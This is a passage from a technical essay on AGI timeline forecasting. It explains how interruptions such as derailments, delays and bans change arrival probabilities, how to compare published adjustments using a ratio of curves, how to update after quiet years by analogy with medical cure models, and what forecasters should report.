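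The newest large survey on AI capabilities comes close to this format. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel for the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. AI Impacts also ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

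Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 gives an unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional dates, or about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the condition that AGI arrives this century.

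The remaining 20% again combines arrivals after 2100 with no arrival. It also includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel disagrees about it or no longer meets. A third question, about the chance that AGI never arrives, would separate most of these cases.

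## Comparing the choices and updating them as years pass

The comparison is fair because each kind of interruption in the running example affects the same 20.3% of futures, which is the share that a 2% yearly risk of derailment stops.

| Treatment of interruptions | Median | 90th percentile | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival within 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 years | 23.3 years | 49.6% | 84.5% | 100% |
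| 2% yearly risk of derailment | 11.4 years | none | 44.4% | 70.7% | 79.7% |
| Delay averaging 5 years in 20.3% of futures | 11.0 years | 25.1 years | 44.9% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Fixed no-arrival probability of 20.3% | 12.8 years | none | 39.6% | 67.4% | 79.7% |

The choice between the delay and the yearly risk affects the later probabilities of arrival much more than the median. Their medians are less than half a year apart, and their probabilities of arrival within 10 years differ by half a percentage point. By year 20 the difference is more than ten points, and in the long run it is twenty.

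A modeller can make the medians equal. A 2% yearly risk gives a median of 11.4 years, and so does a fixed no-arrival probability of just under 12%. A delay averaging 5 years also gives that median if it occurs in 28% of futures. The chance that the milestone never arrives is 20% with the yearly risk, 12% with the fixed probability and zero with the delay, so readers can infer almost nothing about that chance from the median alone.

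### Dividing one curve by the other

Probabilities for several dates are more informative. If a forecaster publishes them both with and without interruptions, a reader can divide one by the other:

R(t) = F_T(t) / F_X(t).

R(t) is the share of arrivals due by time t that still happen by then. Its value at one date shows how much the interruptions reduce arrivals by that date, and its change between dates gives a clue to what kind of interruptions they are.

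| Treatment of interruptions | R at 5 years | R at 10 years | R at 20 years | R at 40 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly risk of derailment | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed no-arrival probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delay in 20.3% of futures | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Research at half speed from year 4 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1 |

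Under a yearly risk, R(t) is the average of exp(−LX) over the futures with X ≤ t. It starts at 1, since the earliest arrivals have faced almost no risk, and falls as later arrivals join the average. A fixed no-arrival probability removes the same share of arrivals at every date, so R stays constant. With a delay, R is low at first because few of the delayed arrivals have happened yet, and it rises towards 1 as they do.

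Comparing the choices at a single date can hide how they differ. At 10 years the yearly risk gives 0.89 and the delay gives 0.90, which both round to 0.9, but by 20 years one figure has risen and the other has fallen.

Medical statisticians use a similar ratio, but of survival probabilities instead of arrival probabilities. *Estimating the loss of lifetime function using flexible parametric relative survival models* describes *relative survival*, the survival of patients divided by that of the general population. If the ratio stops falling, the remaining patients are dying no faster than the general population, and statisticians count them as cured.

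The direction of R doesn't always identify the type of interruption. If shocks recur at 2% a year and each pauses work for 5 years on average, R starts at 1, drops to 0.94 around year 11 and rises to 0.96 by year 26. A reader who looked only at the early years would see R fall and suspect permanent derailment.

A rising ratio can also hide permanent stops. In the earlier example, governments are alarmed by fast progress, and the no-arrival probability is 30% in the faster half of futures and 10% in the slower half. R rises from 0.70 at 10 years to 0.78 at 20 because the later arrivals come from futures with less risk, and it levels off at 0.80. The early rise could be mistaken for the start of a recovery from delays. Only R's long-run level distinguishes late arrivals from ones that never happen, and forecasts seldom extend that far.

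Most real forecasts would need several terms at once. If the running example has a 5% chance that the milestone is impossible, a 0.3% yearly risk of derailment during the work, and the delay from the table, R is 0.84 at 10 years and 0.89 at 20, and levels off at 0.92. R rises because of the delay, and the two permanent terms keep it from reaching 1.

### Two adjustments by forecasters

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead cuts the probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The ratio of the reduced probability to the original is 0.86 for 2030 and at least 0.89 for 2035.

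The ratio rises, so the adjustment looks more like a delay than a yearly risk of derailment. Shrinking the whole curve by a constant proportion would have given about 77% by 2035, and a yearly risk would have given less than that. The evidence is weak, though, because a forecaster who rounds could easily have written 80% for 77%.

The dates support the same conclusion. If the model's hazard of arrival is constant within each period, the model reaches 60% in about March 2029 and 80% in late 2031. Halstead reaches 60% about ten months later and 80% about three years later. A fixed delay in every future would have moved both dates by the same amount, whereas slower progress delays the slow futures more.

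His reasons explain the pattern better than any interruption does. The possible bottleneck in reasoning habits and alignment, and "unknown unknowns", would make the milestone later. Other reasons point to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project reports that he cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research, and that he expected more spending on AI than the model assumed. He also thought the model might miss some above-trend progress in 2026. The ten-point cut was the net result of weighing these reasons.

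Halstead's adjustments don't cover wars or laws, so his adjusted figures still describe X, and a modeller can add interruptions to them. A 2% yearly risk of derailment would lower his 60% to no less than 56%, because even an arrival in January 2030 would come after less than three and a half years of risk. The more defensible rate of 0.3% would lower it by less than one percentage point. Both reductions are much smaller than the change he made because of his doubts about the model.

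Lifland's December 2025 adjustment is harder to test because he gave dates for fixed probabilities. He moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Calculating R requires the model's original probability of arrival by mid-2032. The dates show only that this was between 50% and 90%, though they do rule out some explanations.

A fixed no-arrival probability could hardly have produced this change alone. His 90th percentile limits that probability to less than 10%, so the adjusted median would fall where the original curve is below 55.6%. The original curve would therefore have to rise by less than six percentage points in the year and a half after its median, although it rose by fifty points in the five years before. Such a sudden slowdown is unlikely.

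Lifland stretched the distribution, making the median about 1.3 times as distant from December 2025 and the 90th percentile about 1.6 times as distant. The AI Futures Project says his main reasons were unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He had made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, choosing 2030 when its output was December 2028, and by the end of 2025 he thought his date looked better than the model's.

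His forecast for a later milestone is further evidence that he wasn't allowing for interruptions. By January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for an Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. An allowance for war or regulation would have made both of his medians later.

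In August 2026, Kokotajlo used the same model and moved his date for an Automated Coder one month earlier, with slightly more confidence. Three ways of estimating the requirements for the milestone had given him similar dates, and a comparison of events with the *AI 2027* scenario suggested mid-2027. The three forecasters' "all-things-considered" adjustments thus mostly reflect how much each trusts the model, and reading them as estimates of political risk would give a badly wrong picture of that risk.

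### How the length of the baseline changes the risk

A yearly risk matters less when the work needs fewer years. Suppose each of the running example's two stages takes 2 years on average instead of 6. The median of X falls to 3.4 years, and a 2% yearly risk leaves a no-arrival probability of

1 − 1/(1 + 2 × 0.02)² = 7.5%,

compared with 20.3% before. The risk moves the median by less than two months, instead of sixteen. For small risks, multiplying the hazard by the mean of X gives a quick estimate of the no-arrival probability, here 2% × 4 years, or 8%.

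The other methods give different results. A fixed no-arrival probability stays at 20.3% and moves the shorter median from 3.4 to 4.3 years. A delay averaging 5 years in a fifth of futures moves the median to 3.9 years, a larger proportional change than in the original example. But if shocks come at 2% a year, only 7.5% of futures have one before the work is finished, and the median shifts by about two months.

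Baseline timelines have shortened quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI systems had improved at coding faster than the group expected. That removed about a year and a half of exposure to interruptions, which lowers the chance of one by roughly three percentage points at a hazard rate of 2% a year. By November 2026, all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. Halstead's August figures are therefore useful as an example of an adjustment but no longer represent his view.

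Other readers of the same evidence are less convinced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, although he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that an AI able to do such research would soon master everything else, since data from other fields may be slow to collect.

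This disagreement affects the allowance for interruptions as well as the date. If the risk of derailment is 2% a year, a milestone one year away has a 98% chance of avoiding it, and one ten years away has an 82% chance. Two people who agree about the danger of war can therefore differ by 16 percentage points on the chance that it derails progress, because they expect the milestone at different times.

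A short baseline protects less against interruptions provoked by AI progress than against unrelated ones. Faster progress leaves less time for an unrelated war but gives governments a stronger reason to act. Lifland and colleagues followed their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, and Mowshowitz notes that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. In the shortened example, the yearly risk would have to triple to 6% to bring the no-arrival probability back to 20.3%. A 6% risk is far above the estimates for wars and pandemics, but it isn't absurd for a brief period when several governments are considering a ban. A modeller who expects such a period needs to make the risk depend on progress instead of holding it constant.

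### What quiet years reveal

If ten years pass in the running example without the milestone or a derailment, a forecaster who used a 2% yearly risk should then consider a derailment before the milestone less likely, because less work remains.

By the formula for the two stages, there is a 62.5% chance that only the second remains and a 37.5% chance that the project is still in the first. The absence of a derailment doesn't affect these figures, since the yearly risk is the same in both stages. A project in the second stage has an 89.3% chance of finishing, and one in the first has a 79.7% chance. The chance of eventual arrival is therefore

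0.625 × 0.893 + 0.375 × 0.797 = 85.7%,

and the no-arrival probability has fallen from 20.3% to 14.3%. After 20 quiet years, the chance that only the second stage remains is 76.9%, and the no-arrival probability is 12.9%. It can't fall below 10.7%, the risk of derailment during one whole stage.

A forecaster who used a fixed no-arrival probability has to move the other way. The numbers match those for the 1,000 hypothetical patients, with arrival in place of relapse. After 10 years, 203 of the 604 futures without an arrival will never have one, so the no-arrival probability is 33.6%. After 20 years it is 203 out of 326, or 62%. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule, as Davidson applied it to the chance that AGI is impossible:

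P(never, given no arrival by t) = q / [q + (1 − q) × S_X(t)].

From year 16 onward, "never" is more likely than not, and the forecast no longer has a median.

Both forecasters started at 20.3% and have since seen the same decades pass with no derailment and no arrival. They now disagree because a derailment is visible when it happens, so the first forecaster can rule out any that would have happened by now. The second forecaster can't tell an impossible milestone from a late one, and each year without an arrival makes impossibility more likely.

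A consistent forecaster's later no-arrival probabilities, weighted by how likely each situation is, must average to today's probability. Both forecasters meet this requirement. With the yearly risk, work has been derailed by year 10 in 14.4% of futures, where the probability of no arrival is 100%. Work continues in another 41.2%, where the probability is 14.3%, which adds 5.9 percentage points. The probability is zero in the rest, where the milestone has arrived, so the total is 20.3%. With the fixed probability, the milestone has not arrived by year 10 in 60.4% of futures, and the probability of no arrival there is 33.6%, which again gives 20.3%.

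Doctors use the same rule for patients who may have been cured. Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli (*Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models*, 2026) calculate the chance that a patient without a relapse is still susceptible, which is one minus the formula above. They treat cure as fixed from the start and let later measurements affect only the timing of a relapse among susceptible patients. That assumption suits a milestone that is either possible or impossible, but not a ban, because whether governments impose one in year 12 may not be settled in year 0.

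Mistaking a visible risk for a hidden one can also lead to the wrong explanation. *No cure for cure models* gives an example with 1,406 patients who received bone marrow transplants for leukaemia. Patients over 30 were much more likely than younger ones to die of something else before they could relapse. A model that instead assumed a hidden cured share put the chance of cure at 87% for the older patients and 84% for the younger ones, which suggests that age slightly protects against relapse. Similarly, if bans have stopped some AI projects, a forecaster should count the bans instead of inferring from the missing arrivals that the projects were impossible.

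### When the update is less certain

The rise to 62% depends on knowing how long an arrival should take if it is possible. If the forecaster thinks it equally likely that each stage takes 6 years or 18 years on average, the no-arrival probability after 20 years without arrival is only 37%, because slow research could plausibly explain the wait. Medical estimates have the same weakness. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models* warns that the estimated cured share can be unstable and may change greatly if the rest of the model is wrong.

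A lull in events can make the error worse. *No cure for cure models* simulated 5,000 patients whose risk of relapse rose and fell in waves. The standard tests supported a cured share of about 55% when follow-up ended during the first lull and about 25% with longer follow-up, although the true share was zero. Before raising the chance of "never" after several slow years, an AI forecaster should therefore consider that progress may pick up again.

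Forecasters also learn about the yearly risk itself. If it is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the initial no-arrival probability is 17.5%. Ten years without a derailment reduce the weight on 4% from 50% to 40%. Because less work also remains, the no-arrival probability falls to 10.1%. This fall is steeper than with a known 2% rate because the years without a derailment also make the zero rate more likely.

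When an interruption begins, nobody may know whether it is permanent. Suppose one ban in ten is never lifted and the others last 5 years on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. A new ban then has a 10% chance of being permanent. That chance rises to 23% if the ban is still in force after 5 years, 45% after 10 years and 86% after 20 years. Because a forecaster can see the ban but not whether it is permanent, they need the formula for a hidden share from the day the ban begins.

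Some derailments might be hard to see. Governments could describe a permanent ban as a temporary pause, or research could lose its funding so gradually that no single year marks the end. If the forecaster can see only whether the milestone has arrived, the 2% yearly risk gives a 36% probability of no arrival after 10 years and 69% after 20. Both are higher than with the fixed probability, so the direction of the update depends on what the forecaster can observe as well as on which model is right.

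Updates to X need the same care. Kokotajlo's comparison with *AI 2027* estimates how fast events are moving relative to that scenario and stretches the remaining dates to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This method works well while research runs without a break, but it can overstate the remaining time after a halt. If a halt costs six months of the first two years of a four-year scenario, research has moved at 75% of the planned pace, and stretching the remaining 2.5 years of work gives another 3.3 years. If the halt was a single event, 2.5 years is the better estimate.

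New evidence won't necessarily narrow a forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress might increase it by spreading probability over many later years. In 2026 the evidence pointed to faster progress than the group had expected. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's findings implied. Over a few years, surprises of that size will matter more than any update to a 2% yearly risk.

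### What a forecast should publish

Forecasters should state their condition in the same sentence as their main number. For example, "Median 2032 if no government or company deliberately slows the work" is a forecast of X, so readers who need T know they still have to add the effect of deliberate slowdowns. The sentence should also include the date of the forecast, because every yearly risk is counted from that date.

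The forecaster should then give the probability of arrival, with and without interruptions, by at least three shared dates. Ten, twenty and forty years would suit the running example, but a forecast centred on 2027 needs dates much closer together. Readers can use the probabilities at shared dates to calculate the ratio R, which they can't do from percentiles alone. Exact figures also help, because "nearly 90%" leaves the size of Halstead's later adjustment uncertain by a percentage point or two.

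A forecast should state the chance of no arrival separately from the probability of arrival after the last date. If the forecaster can't settle on one number, a range is still useful. For each interruption, the forecast should give its yearly frequency or one-off probability, the chance that it is permanent, the distribution of its length if it is temporary, and whether faster progress makes it more likely.

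Forecasters should also list their adjustments for technical doubts separately from those for interruptions. Halstead and Lifland both published the model's output next to their own view and explained the difference, which is more than most forecasters do. But Halstead gave only one combined adjustment for all his reasons, so a reader who rejects one of them can't tell how far to move the result.

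Finally, the forecaster should state what would count as a derailment and how a year without one would change the probability of no arrival. For the running example, the forecaster could summarize the main numbers this way: "Without interruptions, the chance of arrival is 50% within 10 years and 85% within 20. With a 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment, those figures drop to 44% and 71%, and the chance of no arrival is 20%. If work is still under way after 10 years, the chance of no arrival falls to 14%."

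### Errors and their symptoms

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Adding interruptions to a forecast that already includes them | The original forecaster mentions war or regulation among the reasons for a late date |
| Dropping the runs that never arrive | The median moves *earlier* when the risk of derailment goes up |
| Treating derailed runs as missing data | The probabilities of arrival and derailment add up to more than 100% |
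| Using the frequency of wars as the risk of permanent derailment | The ceiling falls far below 100% although nearly every past war ended and research resumed |
| Adding the median delay to the median arrival time | A long delay in 40% of futures leaves the forecast unchanged |
| Using a fixed no-arrival probability for a danger that builds up over time | Arrivals due next year shrink by the same proportion as arrivals due in thirty years |
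| Reading all the probability beyond the horizon as "never" | The chance of "never" falls when the forecaster extends the graph |
| Updating a visible risk as if it were hidden | The no-arrival probability rises after years in which work continued normally |
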